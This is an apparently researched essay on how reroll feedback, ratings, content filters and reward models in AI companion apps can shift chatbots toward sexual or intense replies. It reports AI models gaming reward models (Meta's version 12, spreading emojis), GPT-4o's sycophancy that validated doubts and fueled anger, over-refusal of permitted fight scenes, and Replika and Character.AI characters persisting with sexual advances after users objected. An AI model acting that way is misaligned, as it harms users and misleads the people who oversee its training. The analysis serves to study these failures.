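Weighting ratings so that each user counts equally also loses less data than it might seem to. Suppose 950 ordinary users supply 10 ratings each and 50 heavy users supply 81 each, about 30% of the total. A standard formula for effective sample size divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. By that formula, the 13,550 weighted ratings are equivalent to about 10,460 unweighted ones, a loss of 23%. The loss would be larger if many users had rated only one or two replies.

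A cap on ratings per user is simpler, but it has to be low. With a cap of 20, heavy users supply 9.5% of the ratings and explicit replies lose, 86% to 88%. With a cap of 40, which allows heavy users four times as many ratings as everyone else, they supply 17% and explicit replies still win, 87% to 85%. Meta caps the data it takes from each character, but a heavy user can chat with many characters.

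Neither method gives any weight to people who never rate or who have already left. To account for people who never rate, a company could ask a random sample of users for ratings, encourage as many as possible to answer, and give more weight to the kinds of users who rarely respond. To account for people who have left, it would have to keep using their past ratings or ask them why they left. Users with several accounts would still count more than once, and a company might not want to reduce the influence of heavy users if they are also its best customers.

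Weighting users equally can stop a minority from deciding what everyone else gets, but a model that can recognise that minority can still learn to treat it differently. Williams and colleagues never used the same simulated user twice in a training run, so no user had extra influence by chatting more, and the chatbot still learned to single out the 2%.

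## What content filters do to the choices that get recorded

A content filter can only make a single reply milder, because it blocks some intense text and adds none. Its effect on training is harder to predict, because companies train on the choices in their logs and a filter changes which choices are recorded.

### Where a filter can sit

When a filter blocks a user's message, the model doesn't answer, so the log has no candidate replies to choose between. Some apps send a substitute reply instead. Chai told eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, that a separate model answered flagged messages by calling them inappropriate, according to the regulator's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*. If the user rerolls that answer, the log records a cautious reply as rejected.

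A reply filter withholds a reply after the model writes it. Character.AI shows a pop-up when this happens. The effect on training depends on how the company records the withheld reply. If the company leaves it out of the logs, the company learns nothing about how users react to explicit replies. If the company records it as a failure, a reward model trained on the logs learns to give similar replies low scores.

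A filter on the logs runs after the user has read and judged the reply, so it removes the judgement along with the text. Suppose 300 users reroll a refusal, and 200 of them keep a suggestive reply while 100 keep an explicit one. Another 300 users reroll an explicit reply and keep a mild one. Explicit replies have lost 300 comparisons and won 100. If the company deletes every pair that contains explicit text, only the 200 pairs in which users chose a suggestive reply over a refusal remain. The filter has deleted all 300 rerolls of explicit replies but only 100 of the 300 rerolls of refusals.

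eSafety asked four companies where they checked for pornography between July and September 2025. It didn't test their answers.

| App | User messages | Replies | Chats used for fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | All models | All models | Yes |
| Chai | Some models | Models it hosted itself | Yes |
| Nomi | Some models, but not its own | Some models, but not its main one | Reported checks only for child abuse and self-harm |
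| Chub AI | No | No | Didn't train on users' chats |

Chai checked replies with a reward model and used a "Family Friendly Score" to penalise toxic ones during fine-tuning. So by 2025 its training included some pressure against pornography. It is unclear how strong that pressure was, because Chai also let users switch on adult content.

### Why replies gather below the line

If users prefer intense replies and a filter blocks those above a certain intensity, the replies they keep will cluster just below that limit. Suppose intensity follows a bell curve and the filter blocks anything more than one standard deviation above the model's average, or about 16% of replies. A user looks at four permitted replies and keeps the most intense. The half standard deviation just below the limit contains 18% of the permitted replies but 54% of the kept ones.

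The filter still makes the chat milder overall. Kept replies average 0.47 standard deviations above the model's usual level with it and 1.03 without it.

A filter's mistakes on borderline replies can reverse the direction of selection. In an earlier example, users kept 72% of suggestive replies and 60% of mild ones. If the filter wrongly blocks more than one in six suggestive replies, and the company counts each blocked reply as rejected, the recorded keep rate for suggestive replies falls below 60% and training favours mild ones. If the company leaves blocked replies out of the log, training still favours suggestive replies.

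### Borderline posts on social media

Mark Zuckerberg described a similar pattern in November 2018, when he told reporters that people engaged more with content as it got closer to what Facebook prohibited, and that this seemed to be true wherever the company drew the line (transcript in Facebook, 2018). Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, note that he also wrote that engagement rose even when people later said they disliked the content.

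If engagement rises as posts get closer to the line, wherever the line is drawn, people are probably responding to how sensational the posts are rather than to the line itself. The rule then removes the posts that would likely have drawn the most engagement. However, Zuckerberg gave no figures on the call, and later experiments have produced conflicting results on how much this kind of content matters.

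Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, used a browser extension to hide toxic posts and comments from randomly chosen users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. One of the researchers gives the main figures in ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025). Among the 742 participants, those with the filter spent about 9% less time on Facebook each day and more time on other sites, such as Reddit. Their own posts also became less toxic. In a separate survey experiment, people who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to click through to the comments, although some of those posts left them worse off by the researchers' measure.

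Grüning and Katsaros tested content filters in two randomised trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, with 100,000 users in each, and found almost no effect on behaviour. The stronger filter cut views of offensive posts by 95%, but people visited, read and posted about as much as before, and wrote just as many offensive posts.

The difference may come from how much each filter hid. The browser extension hid anything with a toxicity score of at least 0.2 out of 1, while Nextdoor's threshold was 0.7. Before the Nextdoor trial, only about one in 1,700 posts seen by the comparison group met that threshold, so removing nearly all such posts changed little. Neither study tested Zuckerberg's claim directly by measuring how engagement varied with distance from a prohibited line. Both also studied rudeness, which people may enjoy from a fictional villain even if they dislike it from neighbours.

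A filter's effect may also depend on whether people notice it. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, analysed 412 million Facebook comments and found that deleting comments reduced later rule-breaking in short threads, while hiding them had little effect. Grüning and Katsaros point out that Facebook notified people only when their comments were deleted. Roleplay users usually notice a refusal, but many respond by trying again.

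### When a refusal counts as a failure

The best evidence on how users react to refusals comes from general chatbots. A model may refuse a message in one chat and answer a nearly identical one in another. Because chance partly decides which user gets the refusal, Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, compared such chats to estimate the effect of a refusal. The estimates were precise for 13 combinations of model and user group. In seven of them, a refusal lowered the chance that the user sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

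One of those six was a group of GPT-3.5 Turbo users who often persisted after a refusal. Of all their messages after refusals, 41% were empty, which made the model answer again, much like a reroll. Of those with text, 78% repeated or escalated the request. A continuation label would mark these refusals as good because the user kept chatting, while a reroll label would mark them as bad. In groups where refusals made people leave, a continuation label would mark them as bad too.

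Raw logs can also make refusals seem to drive away more people than they do. With the model Koala-13B, users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer, but only about 3 points less likely once Kireyev accounted for what users had asked. People who sent risky messages tended to leave early whatever the model said.

Suppose a roleplay model refuses or deflects in 20% of its replies to romantic scenes. Users keep 40% of these cautious replies and 85% of the others, and the company trains each new model to imitate the kept replies. The share of cautious replies falls to 10.5% after one round and 2.5% after three. This happens even if the company removes every explicit reply from the training data.

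Reducing refusals doesn't necessarily make replies more explicit. A model that closely imitates its training data will replace refusals with the kinds of permitted replies in that data. The risk of more explicit replies is greater with DPO or reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to avoid refusals without showing it what to write instead. If the original model could already write explicit scenes, some of the probability taken from refusals may shift to those scenes.

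Han and colleagues at Meta saw this kind of bias in a real product. The reward model they trained to predict heart reactions sometimes penalised valid refusals. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier barely helped, so they relied on a separate safety reward instead. Even with that reward, both versions they trained with the heart reward scored somewhat worse on safety than the version trained without it.

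Liu and colleagues focused on complaints when they tried to improve a model, because they had found problems with praise. But complaints include objections to correct refusals, so a company that uses only complaints still has to separate those out.

*WildReward* (2026) describes a way to do this. Before treating a user's dissatisfaction as a label, a language model checks whether the chatbot refused and whether the request was harmful. This should work well when the chatbot mistook a recipe for something dangerous. Roleplay is harder because the instructions list sexual content as harmful and creative writing as harmless, and an adult's erotic story fits both categories.

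### Mistaken refusals

Many refusals are mistakes, and a company has good reason to reduce them. In 404 Media's *‘No Bot is Themselves Anymore’*, a Character.AI user who didn't want sexual roleplay complained that the filter kept interfering. Their chatbot of Juri Han, a character from the fighting game *Street Fighter*, would no longer fight. Meta has reported fewer mistaken refusals from its character models.

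How a model refuses matters as well as how often. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a user study, found that direct refusals drew the most negative reactions and partial compliance the least negative. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), researchers trained models to help as much as they safely could instead of simply refusing. The models became more helpful, and in a controlled comparison they were also safer on requests that could have a harmless or harmful purpose.

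A company therefore can't interpret a falling refusal rate without counting refusals of permitted and prohibited requests separately. If the model starts writing Juri Han's fights again but still declines explicit scenes, training has corrected a mistake. If both kinds of refusal fall, training has also made the model less cautious.

### Replies that get past a filter

The more times a user rerolls, the more likely the reply filter is to miss something explicit. A second filter, applied to the logs before training, may catch what the first one missed. If each filter misses 5% of explicit replies and their errors are independent, one in 400 explicit replies gets into the training data. If the company uses the same classifier for both checks, the second removes nothing more, and one in 20 gets in.

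The few explicit replies that get past the filter can carry extra weight in training if each wins several preference pairs. Training on them could also teach the model to write explicit scenes in wording that the classifier doesn't recognise.

Character.AI and Chai both told eSafety that they screened users' chats for pornography before training, but neither published numerical error rates. In three months, Character.AI confirmed 3,164 user reports of pornography as rule violations. Its filters therefore missed some material, but the number of reports doesn't measure how much, because users who had sought it out had little reason to report it.

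Users who try to evade a filter produce mostly data that isn't explicit. In an earlier example, a user averaged nine rerolls to get a reply that appeared 10% of the time. If a filter blocks nine out of ten such replies, the chance falls to 1% and the average rises to 99 rerolls, which few people would make. If the user stops after five draws, the filter raises the average only from 3.1 rerolls per message to 3.9, but 95% of searches now end without an explicit reply. The log fills with mild replies and refusals that the user rejected, and a pornography filter won't remove them.

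Filtering also limits what researchers can see. The public version of the WildChat dataset leaves out conversations that a moderation classifier flagged. Kireyev needed the restricted version because most of the useful variation between refusals and answers was in the flagged conversations.

### Filtering sex but not violence

An app that filters sexual content but allows violence could make violent replies more common. Suppose 20% of candidate replies are explicit, 10% are violent, and a user accepts the first explicit or violent reply among four draws. Without a filter, 25% of the replies this user keeps are violent. If the app blocks explicit replies and the user draws four permitted ones, 41% are violent. Nothing changes for users who want romance and not violence.

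Public evidence doesn't show whether this happens. Character.AI prohibits pornography, yet Futurism reported in March 2026 that characters based on mass murderers were still available there. But an app can allow a violent character and still block violent replies, as Juri Han's case suggests. eSafety asked the companies about pornography, self-harm and child abuse but not about violence, so its findings don't show how differently they treat pornography and violence.

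### When platforms change their filters

A change in filter policy could serve as a natural experiment if someone measured replies before and after it, but published accounts mostly describe users' reactions. In 2023, Replika restricted erotic roleplay, and 404 Media reports that many users felt rejected by characters they had known for months or years. In June 2024, Character.AI users complained that characters had become repetitive and stopped responding to romance. The company denied making major changes but said some users might have been in a test. One user thought the characters had been unusually good, and more adult, in the weeks before.

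The effects of Character.AI's changes in spring 2026 are even harder to separate. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’* describes new filters, advertisements, usage limits, age checks and a replacement for several popular models, all within a few weeks. The most popular comment in one feedback thread called the new model "way over dramatic". A filter that shifts intensity from sex to emotion could explain this, but a quirk of the new model could explain it equally well.

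Filter changes also affect who stays to give feedback. Carolina News & Reporter reported that some Character.AI users who found its filter too strict moved to more adult sites, although another user found the filter "surprisingly easy" to get past. In an earlier example, users who preferred explicit replies supplied 30% of the ratings, and explicit replies won as long as that share stayed above 13.5%. If two-thirds of these users left, their share would fall to 12.5% and explicit replies would lose. The apps they joined would get more feedback favouring explicit replies.

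The same problem makes it hard to isolate the effect of Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chat for under-18s. A lawyer for families suing the company told Fortune (2025) that it hadn't explained how it would verify ages, so some teenagers may have stayed. The lawyer later told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) that smaller competitors were capturing the company's former users. A change in Character.AI's replies after the ban could therefore come from a change in who uses it as well as from the new rules.

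Australia allows a cleaner comparison because some companies changed their rules only there. Chub AI told eSafety that it had blocked all explicit characters for Australian users from July 2025, three months before it left the country. Comparing its logs for those users with logs from other countries over the same months could show whether the block led users to choose violent characters, reroll more or stop using the service. Chub AI didn't train on users' chats, so the comparison would measure the block's effect on users' behaviour but not on a model.

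### Can evasion start an escalation?

Evading the filter probably can't start an escalation in explicit content by itself, because it depends on users already wanting what the filter blocks. It can increase these users' influence by making them reroll more, and it can determine which explicit or suggestive replies they get. Without the filter, they would still prefer explicit replies and would find them more easily.

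Mistaken refusals could push a model toward sexual content even when users don't want it. Users who only want a sword fight will reroll a reply in which the character refuses to draw a sword. If training on those choices teaches the model to avoid refusals in general, it may also become less likely to refuse explicit requests, or to steer away from a sexual turn that nobody asked for. A researcher could test this by training an open-weight model only on pairs in which a fight scene beat a refusal to write one, then comparing how often it refuses sexual requests before and after training. If the rate stays the same, the filter explanation depends on users who wanted explicit content from the start.

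## Does the feedback signal itself favour extreme replies?

Some feedback signals favour extreme replies and others favour mild ones, even when the users and chats are the same. The cleanest comparison uses public logs from BlenderBot, a general chatbot that Meta put online in 2022. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) trained several reward models on these logs, changing only the rule that marked a reply as good.

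### The same chats with different labels

The logs contained 3.1 million BlenderBot replies. One rule counted a reply as good if the user answered it at all. Others required an answer of at least 5 or 20 words, or an answer of at least 5 words that a classifier judged positive or joyful. For each test conversation, BlenderBot generated 20 candidate replies, and the researchers kept the one the reward model scored highest. GPT-3.5 then checked 200 of the kept replies for each rule, and human annotators compared some or all of them with BlenderBot's usual replies.

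| What the reward model predicted | Controversial | Unfriendly | Lead in human comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (usual replies) | 17% | 9% | – |
| The user answers | 24.5% | 12.5% | −1 |
| An answer of 20 words or more | 17% | 12.5% | +12 |
| A positive answer of five words or more | 9.5% | 6% | +6.5 |
| A joyful answer of five words or more | 8.5% | 6% | +9.5 |

The last column is the percentage of comparisons that the new replies won minus the percentage they lost.

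With only 200 replies per row, the rise in controversial replies from 17% to 24.5% is borderline evidence of a real effect, and the rise in unfriendly ones could easily be chance. The gap between 24.5% and 8.5% is much too large to be chance. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the label matters than that any label made BlenderBot more extreme than it already was.

Annotators didn't prefer the replies that users were most likely to answer. Pang and colleagues suspect that some of these replies provoked people into writing back. Questions probably prompted answers too, since the share of replies seeking information rose from 32.5% to 47.5%. But that share also rose to 49% with the joyful label, so replies can include more questions without being more controversial.

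Selection for controversy was probably weak. If 17% of the candidates were controversial and scores followed a bell curve, controversial replies would need to score about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on average to be chosen 24.5% of the time. A reward model that always ranked them first would have chosen one 98% of the time. With four candidates instead of 20, the same advantage would raise the share from 17% to about 21%. Under the joyful label, controversial replies scored roughly 0.4 standard deviations lower on average.

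Pang and colleagues didn't measure sexual content, and a controversial opinion is different from a violent scene. They also didn't weight users equally, so the first label could partly reflect the tastes of people who chat the most.

Still, the result matters for companion apps because Chai has also trained a reward model to predict whether users will respond. Its 2023 version predicted further ahead. Pang and colleagues tried something similar by predicting how many more messages the user would send, but their best classifier was right only 59% of the time on a balanced test, so they dropped it. We can therefore learn little from the BlenderBot results about labels based on many later messages.

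The joyful label can also be wrong in roleplay, because a user playing a murder suspect might enjoy writing a furious answer to the detective. A classifier that detects only the anger would mark the detective's reply as bad, and training on such labels would make villains and tragedies harder to write. Pang and colleagues raise a related concern that reducing controversial messages might also discourage conversations about serious matters such as social injustice.

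A label based on pleasure can also increase emotional intensity while reducing conflict. When Meta trained its general assistant to earn heart reactions, the assistant's replies became more cheerful. Han and colleagues found that hearts increased most in roleplay, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. The assistant also asked about half as many follow-up questions, because users often gave hearts at the end of a conversation. BlenderBot asked more questions when the label rewarded answers, so two signals that both seem to measure whether users liked a reply can have opposite effects on how often a model asks questions.

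### How Meta trained its character models

The most detailed public account of these signals in a character product is Nie and colleagues' report on the models behind Meta's user-made characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta built 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025, and tested the eight built after the July 2024 public launch on randomly chosen users for a week each. Seven of the eight increased both how regularly people used the characters (engagement breadth) and how much they used them (engagement depth). The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

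Depth is an average over everyone who used the characters at all, so very heavy users can affect it a lot. Breadth limits each person's influence, because the most anyone can do is be active every day of the test. A version that raised depth but not breadth might be pleasing only a minority. The successful versions at Meta raised both, which is weak evidence that this was not happening there.

The gains in engagement don't show that characters became more intense. Some came from letting users request images, which raised breadth by 1.7%, and letting characters send images unprompted contributed to a further 2.1% gain in the next version. Nie and colleagues report that the share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60% over the 15 versions, while preachy replies became less common. They don't report how romantic, sexual or violent the replies were. Meta automatically rejected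 messages and replies that it classed as unsafe, and filtered its logs before training, so much of the most explicit material was probably missing anyway.

The main reward came from trained annotators, who read the character's description and the conversation, then chose the more engaging of two replies. Paid annotators don't need to want the scene themselves, so private tastes may affect their choices less than they affect users' clicks. But choosing the more engaging reply can still favour intensity, since an annotator could reasonably find a threat or a confession of love more engaging than small talk.

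Annotators also disagreed with each other. When three of them judged each pair, a reward model trained on their choices agreed with a randomly chosen annotator 60% of the time. When all three agreed, the model matched them 71% of the time. Older preference data also became less useful. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 predicted only 51% of annotators' choices correctly in a December batch of live chats, little better than chance. A company's measurement of its selection gradient might therefore be out of date a few months later.

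Users' reactions carried less weight than annotators' preferences. Meta trained separate models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation, give a heart, thumbs up or thumbs down, or write feedback. Nie and colleagues mention regenerating a reply as another signal, but don't list a reroll predictor among those they tested. They used only the predictions for continuing and for thumbs up, as extra scores when choosing fine-tuning examples. The prediction for continuing resembles the label that produced BlenderBot's most controversial replies.

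### Why Meta kept user signals out of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can amplify small errors in the reward, and Nie and colleagues concluded that their user signals had too many of them.

The timing of ratings can bias the feedback. If a character asks what kind of story the user wants and then tells a good one, the user will probably rate the story. A reward model trained on thumbs then learns to favour long, concrete replies over questions, even if the question made the story good. Users also tend to give a thumbs up at the end of a chat, when both sides are saying thank you and good night. Training on those ratings rewards flattery, which may be warmer but has little to do with sex or violence.

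The reward model can also score a reply highly because of the messages before it. If the user was already delighted two messages ago, almost any reply may get a thumbs up. Nie and colleagues found that their models relied too much on the mood of earlier messages and too little on the reply itself.

The bias most relevant to sexual content comes from differences between kinds of chat. The ratio of positive to negative ratings varied a lot between uses such as romantic roleplay and image requests. A reward model can therefore predict ratings fairly well from the kind of chat alone. Nie and colleagues don't say which kind got better ratings, so the bias could favour romantic roleplay or count against it.

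Suppose romantic chats get 90% positive ratings and detective stories get 60%. A reward model that recognises only the kind of chat gives every candidate in a romance 0.9 and every candidate in a detective story 0.6. These scores don't affect the choice among candidates for a single message, because they all tie. But if the company keeps only examples that score above 0.8, it will train on every romance and no detective stories.

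The larger danger is that the reward model detects romance from the reply itself. Suppose a user wants to solve a murder, and the detective flirts in one of four candidate replies. That candidate looks like part of a romance, so it might score 0.9 while the others score 0.6, and best-of-4 selection would then show it to the user. Training on the label would have turned a difference between chats into a preference between replies, even though nobody in this example prefers flirting detectives. The result could be unsolicited sexual content. Meta's report doesn't show that this happened, but it does show that the ratings contained the kind of difference that could cause it.

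Romance also became overrepresented for a reason unrelated to ratings. Meta wanted to train on difficult prompts, meaning conversations where the model struggled to write a good next reply. Longer conversations got systematically lower reward scores, so picking the prompts whose replies had the lowest average reward made roleplay and romantic prompts four times as common in the training sample as they should have been.

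Training on more romantic prompts doesn't automatically make replies more romantic, since the model might learn to write better love scenes or to stop repeating itself in them. But the extra training gives any existing bias in romantic scenes more chances to affect the weights, and some of that change may spread to other scenes. Nie and colleagues found it more reliable to select prompts whose candidate replies got very different scores, which avoids confusing long chats with difficult ones. However, a prompt that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers with a passionate scene could also produce a wide spread of scores, so this rule might select many prompts near a content filter's limit.

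### A bad update and a stubborn emoji

Replacing users with annotators doesn't remove the risk, as Meta's version 12 shows. That update won 70.7% of reward score comparisons on user traffic but reduced engagement depth, and it won only 43.7% on internal traffic. Emoji use also jumped around this time. Nie and colleagues concluded that the model had started producing replies that the reward model couldn't score reliably.

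This failure involved annotators' preferences, so noisy clicks can't be the whole explanation. Any reward model becomes less reliable when training produces replies unlike those it learned from. A rising reward therefore may not mean that a roleplay company's users want what the model is now doing. Replies could keep getting more intense after users had stopped enjoying them, because the reward model was trained on few examples that extreme and extrapolated from milder ones.

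Besides trying to keep the win rate below 65%, Meta began to treat a large gap between the results on user and internal traffic as a warning. These precautions limit how much each update changes the model, so they should reduce accidental drift. But they don't change which replies the feedback favours, so a slight preference for explicit ones could still add up over many small updates.

Nie and colleagues also tested whether hiding a trait from the reward model would stop the trait from spreading. They removed every emoji from the text before the reward model scored it. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning.

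Their explanation is that the chatbot imitates the conversation history, which still contained emojis. This is plausible, but the emojis could also have spread if cheerful wording earned more reward and cheerful replies usually contained emojis. Repeating the training with emojis removed from the histories as well would help to separate the two explanations.

Under either explanation, deleting explicit words before scoring may not be enough to control sexual content. Replies could still earn reward for suggestive pacing or affection, and explicit words could return with them. If the histories contain explicit scenes, the chatbot could also learn to continue them, regardless of what text the reward model scores.

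Conversation histories can also carry a trait from one version of a model to the next. Meta trained on prompts from recent chats, which included replies by the version then in use. If that version flirted a lot, the next one would train on flirtatious histories. A kept reply similarly affects later replies within a single chat, but training can spread the effect to people who never saw the original reply. Meta had a good commercial reason to use recent prompts, since in a live test they produced 10.6% more engagement depth than prompts from older versions.

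To address this, Meta edited stock phrases and faulty formatting out of both the prompts and the training replies, and checked the model's output after each stage of training. A roleplay company could do the same for unwanted sexual turns, although removing them without ruining the story is harder than removing phrases or formatting.

### When live tests miss the problem

OpenAI's problem with GPT-4o in April 2025 involved similar signals but a different kind of extreme reply. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered people and also responded in ways that included "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". These replies are emotionally intense, but the model was a general assistant and the company didn't report a rise in sexual content.

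The new reward from thumbs ratings was one of several changes, along with fresher data and better use of memory. OpenAI believes these changes were harmful in combination, though each had looked beneficial on its own. User feedback probably amplified the resulting change in behaviour, but OpenAI didn't publish a test that isolated the effect of the feedback.

The live test before release didn't reveal the problem. It measured signals such as thumbs ratings and usage, and the few users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it three days later. A test that relies on the same kind of feedback as training can easily repeat the mistake made in training. A roleplay company could run a perfect randomised trial, find that users chat more and give better ratings, and still not know whether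 the characters had become more sexual unless it measured that separately.

Ratings can also favour harmful conversations without such an update. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs ratings of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, and found that conversations with a moderate or severe potential to undermine users' own judgement had a higher share of thumbs up than conversations overall. But this compares different conversations, and people who want strong validation may simply rate more generously.

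### A measured gradient for sexual content

Meta's comparison of chosen and rejected replies could also measure how strongly selection favours sexual content, but Nie and colleagues don't report using it that way.

The closest published measurement comes from LMArena, a site where people send a message to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, analysed its votes and six other sets of comparisons. For each set, they trained a small neural network to describe the difference between the two replies in a pair using a handful of 32 features. GPT-5 then named each feature from five example pairs. The researchers estimated how much each feature changed a reply's chance of winning when the two replies had the same length.

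On LMArena, replies with sexual or intimate roleplay or descriptions had a win rate 14 percentage points higher than replies without them, which means they would win about 57% of otherwise evenly matched comparisons. Such content was present in 9% of comparisons. Refusing a request reduced the win rate by 31 points, so the researchers checked whether refusals explained the result for sexual content. The result persisted when they controlled for refusals and when they removed every pair in which either reply explicitly refused.

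Under the earlier formula for learning from comparisons, with a penalty weight β of 0.1, training on a 57% majority would raise the share of sexual or intimate replies from 10% to 65%. This estimate applies to messages like those in the comparisons, where such a reply was a realistic option, not to all requests.

Another of Movva and colleagues' results makes the 57% less certain. A second LMArena feature, which GPT-5 described as producing explicit or erotic content instead of refusing, came with a win rate only one point higher, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. That is surprising if people dislike refusals and like sexual replies. The two features may capture different requests, or one of GPT-5's descriptions may be misleading. The researchers treat these descriptions as a starting point for reading the examples. Their estimates are also correlations, so something else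 about the more intimate replies, such as better prose, may have attracted the votes.

Annotators can show the opposite preference. In HH-RLHF, a collection of comparisons from Anthropic, replies that went along with violent or illegal requests did 14 points worse than refusals, and a neutral tone without profanity improved a reply's chances by 14 points. Many of those requests were probably for real-world help, so the result may not apply to roleplaying a murderer. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) also found that people were more likely to reject toxic replies in its comparisons, although chosen and rejected replies overlapped a lot. The direction of selection, as well as its strength, can therefore depend on whether users or annotators rate the replies.

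There doesn't seem to be a published gradient for rerolls or ratings on a roleplay app. A company with the logs could easily calculate one. If 9% of reroll pairs contained one sexual reply and one non-sexual reply, 11,000 pairs would give about 1,000 useful comparisons, enough to estimate how often the sexual reply wins to within about three percentage points. In 2023, Chai's users rerolled around 14 million replies a day. The company would need to separate sexual, violent and emotionally intense replies, and to check whether a few users supplied most of the pairs.

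Movva and colleagues demonstrated a method that could help with the last check. Using a dataset that identified each annotator, they estimated individual preferences as well as the average. Annotators generally preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. The same analysis of sexual replies could show whether most users slightly prefer them or a minority strongly prefers them, which can't be determined from LMArena's overall result.

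### Changing the label

A company that finds an unwanted preference can correct some of its training data. Movva and colleagues reversed the winner in up to 1,000 LMArena pairs where voters had most clearly favoured an unsafe reply over a refusal. A reward model trained on the original votes made the safe choice in 8.9% of tests, against 25% for guessing. A model trained on the corrected votes did so in 46.2%, with no measurable loss in other abilities such as mathematics.

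This is encouraging because it required no new ratings and changed only a small part of the data. But the researchers tested a reward model on a benchmark, not a chatbot with users. In roleplay, reversing every vote for a sexual reply would also penalise scenes that adults had requested. Before reversing any votes, a company would need to distinguish those scenes from replies that ignored a user's age, refusal or chosen story.

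Another option is not to treat continued use as approval. *WildReward* labels replies by what the user writes next, and counts a user who just continues as neutral unless the reply was clearly good or bad. A reply gets a positive label only if the user builds on it with obvious interest or approval. This would exclude many of the ambiguous continuations that probably affected BlenderBot, but it makes the labels depend more on emotional language. In roleplay, the classifier would have to tell whether "I can't believe you did that!" came from a delighted user or an upset one.

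Users' written complaints can identify what went wrong, so they should be more informative than a thumbs down, but the extra detail doesn't guarantee better training. Liu and colleagues found that training on the content of feedback improved answers to short questions but not to longer, more complex ones.

*Learning through Discernment* (2026), a study of small models that learn from their users, recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result, ignoring unclear reactions, and mixing in verified outcomes where they exist. Users can check a few things in roleplay, such as whether the character remembered their name or stopped when asked, but they can't check a love scene the way they can check whether a restaurant booking worked.

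Those checks could give a roleplay company a reward that depends less on intensity. The company could also ask users why they rerolled, with answers such as "too explicit", "too tame", "out of character" and "just curious". The first two would be direct evidence about sexual intensity, so a user who rejected a sexual advance would no longer produce the same label as one who rejected a refusal. Training could ignore the last. Some users wouldn't answer, and others would choose at random to dismiss the question, so the company would still have to check who responded.

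## What users report, and what else could cause it

The largest published set of complaints about unsolicited sexual content comes from reviews of Replika on the Google Play Store. *AI-induced sexual harassment* started with 154,315 English reviews posted between September 2017 and October 2023. The researchers dropped very short and very long reviews, then used software to pick out the 35,105 negative ones. GPT-3.5 flagged 1,040 of those as complaints of sexual harassment, and human annotators rejected 240, leaving 800.

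Of the 800 harassment complaints, 177 (22.1%) described persistent advances, often after the user had objected. Another 317 were too vague to classify. Among the 483 that gave some detail, about 37% described persistent advances. The 177 complaints make up 0.5% of the negative reviews and 0.1% of all reviews collected. None of these percentages estimates how often harassment happened, because most people never review an app.

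Some details help narrow down the cause. In 79 reviews the advances began unusually early, in one case within five minutes. The user's rerolls can hardly explain these early advances, since there was almost no conversation to steer. In 85 reviews, users said Replika's controls had failed. The advances continued after they downvoted replies, told the chatbot to stop, or set the relationship to something like brother or mentor.

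Replika could have learned from feedback even if one user's downvotes had no effect, because a company that pools everyone's votes can easily train a model that doesn't reflect any one person's. Replika's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, wrote on Reddit that by August 2021 the app was using its own version of GPT-2, fine-tuned on user feedback. The study doesn't report what kind of feedback this was or which replies it favoured. It cites research that found Replika's main users were young men, a group more inclined to start offensive conversations with chatbots. If these users also gave most of the feedback, training could have favoured sexual replies without a small minority outvoting everyone else.

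### Too much and too little on one platform

Kieserman and colleagues read 2,078 Reddit posts, mostly from communities about Character.AI. A small group of users disliked how easily characters turned a conversation romantic or sexual, but far more were frustrated that characters weren't sexual enough.

The researchers didn't count either complaint, because they wanted to describe the range of experiences rather than measure how common each was. They also chose 830 of the posts for being about addiction to the site. "Far more common" therefore describes this set of posts, and we can't use it to estimate a ratio for all users.

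A model that is equally sexual with everyone could produce both complaints, that it is too tame and that it is too sexual. Suppose 600 of 1,000 users want a sexual scene and 400 don't, and 10% of the model's replies are sexual in every chat. The 600 find nine replies in ten too tame, and the 400 find one in ten unwelcome. If the company halves the rate, it helps the 400 but annoys the 600 more. Both groups complain because the model doesn't adjust to what each user wants, and changing its average intensity wouldn't fix that.

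The two groups may also have been complaining about different kinds of reply. Many who wanted more blamed the filter. One user said it blocked even kissing and cuddling, although others posted explicit scenes that had got past it. Those who wanted less described flirting in family roleplays and love affairs that started too soon. A filter that looks for explicit wording can interrupt a consensual love scene between an adult user and an adult character, yet miss unwelcome flirting. The same person could make both complaints about different stories.

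### Sixteen young adults with AI partners

Reviews and Reddit posts rarely include much of the conversation, but 13 of the 16 people interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) shared parts of their chat logs. All 16 had had a romantic relationship with an AI as young adults. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a second paper on the same people, dates the interviews to spring and summer 2026. The participants had used 14 products between them, including Character.AI, Replika and ChatGPT. Many described benefits, such as better wellbeing and new social skills, but some felt unable to quit or lost interest in dating people.

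Two women described unwanted sexual behaviour from AI characters. One said her companion on the app Maoxiang turned every topic into something sexual. When she objected, it answered that their relationship had reached that stage. The other was roleplaying a dinner on Character.AI when the character began making suggestive remarks. It apologised when she told it to stop, then started again. A male participant, by contrast, had picked Kindroid because it could make explicit images.

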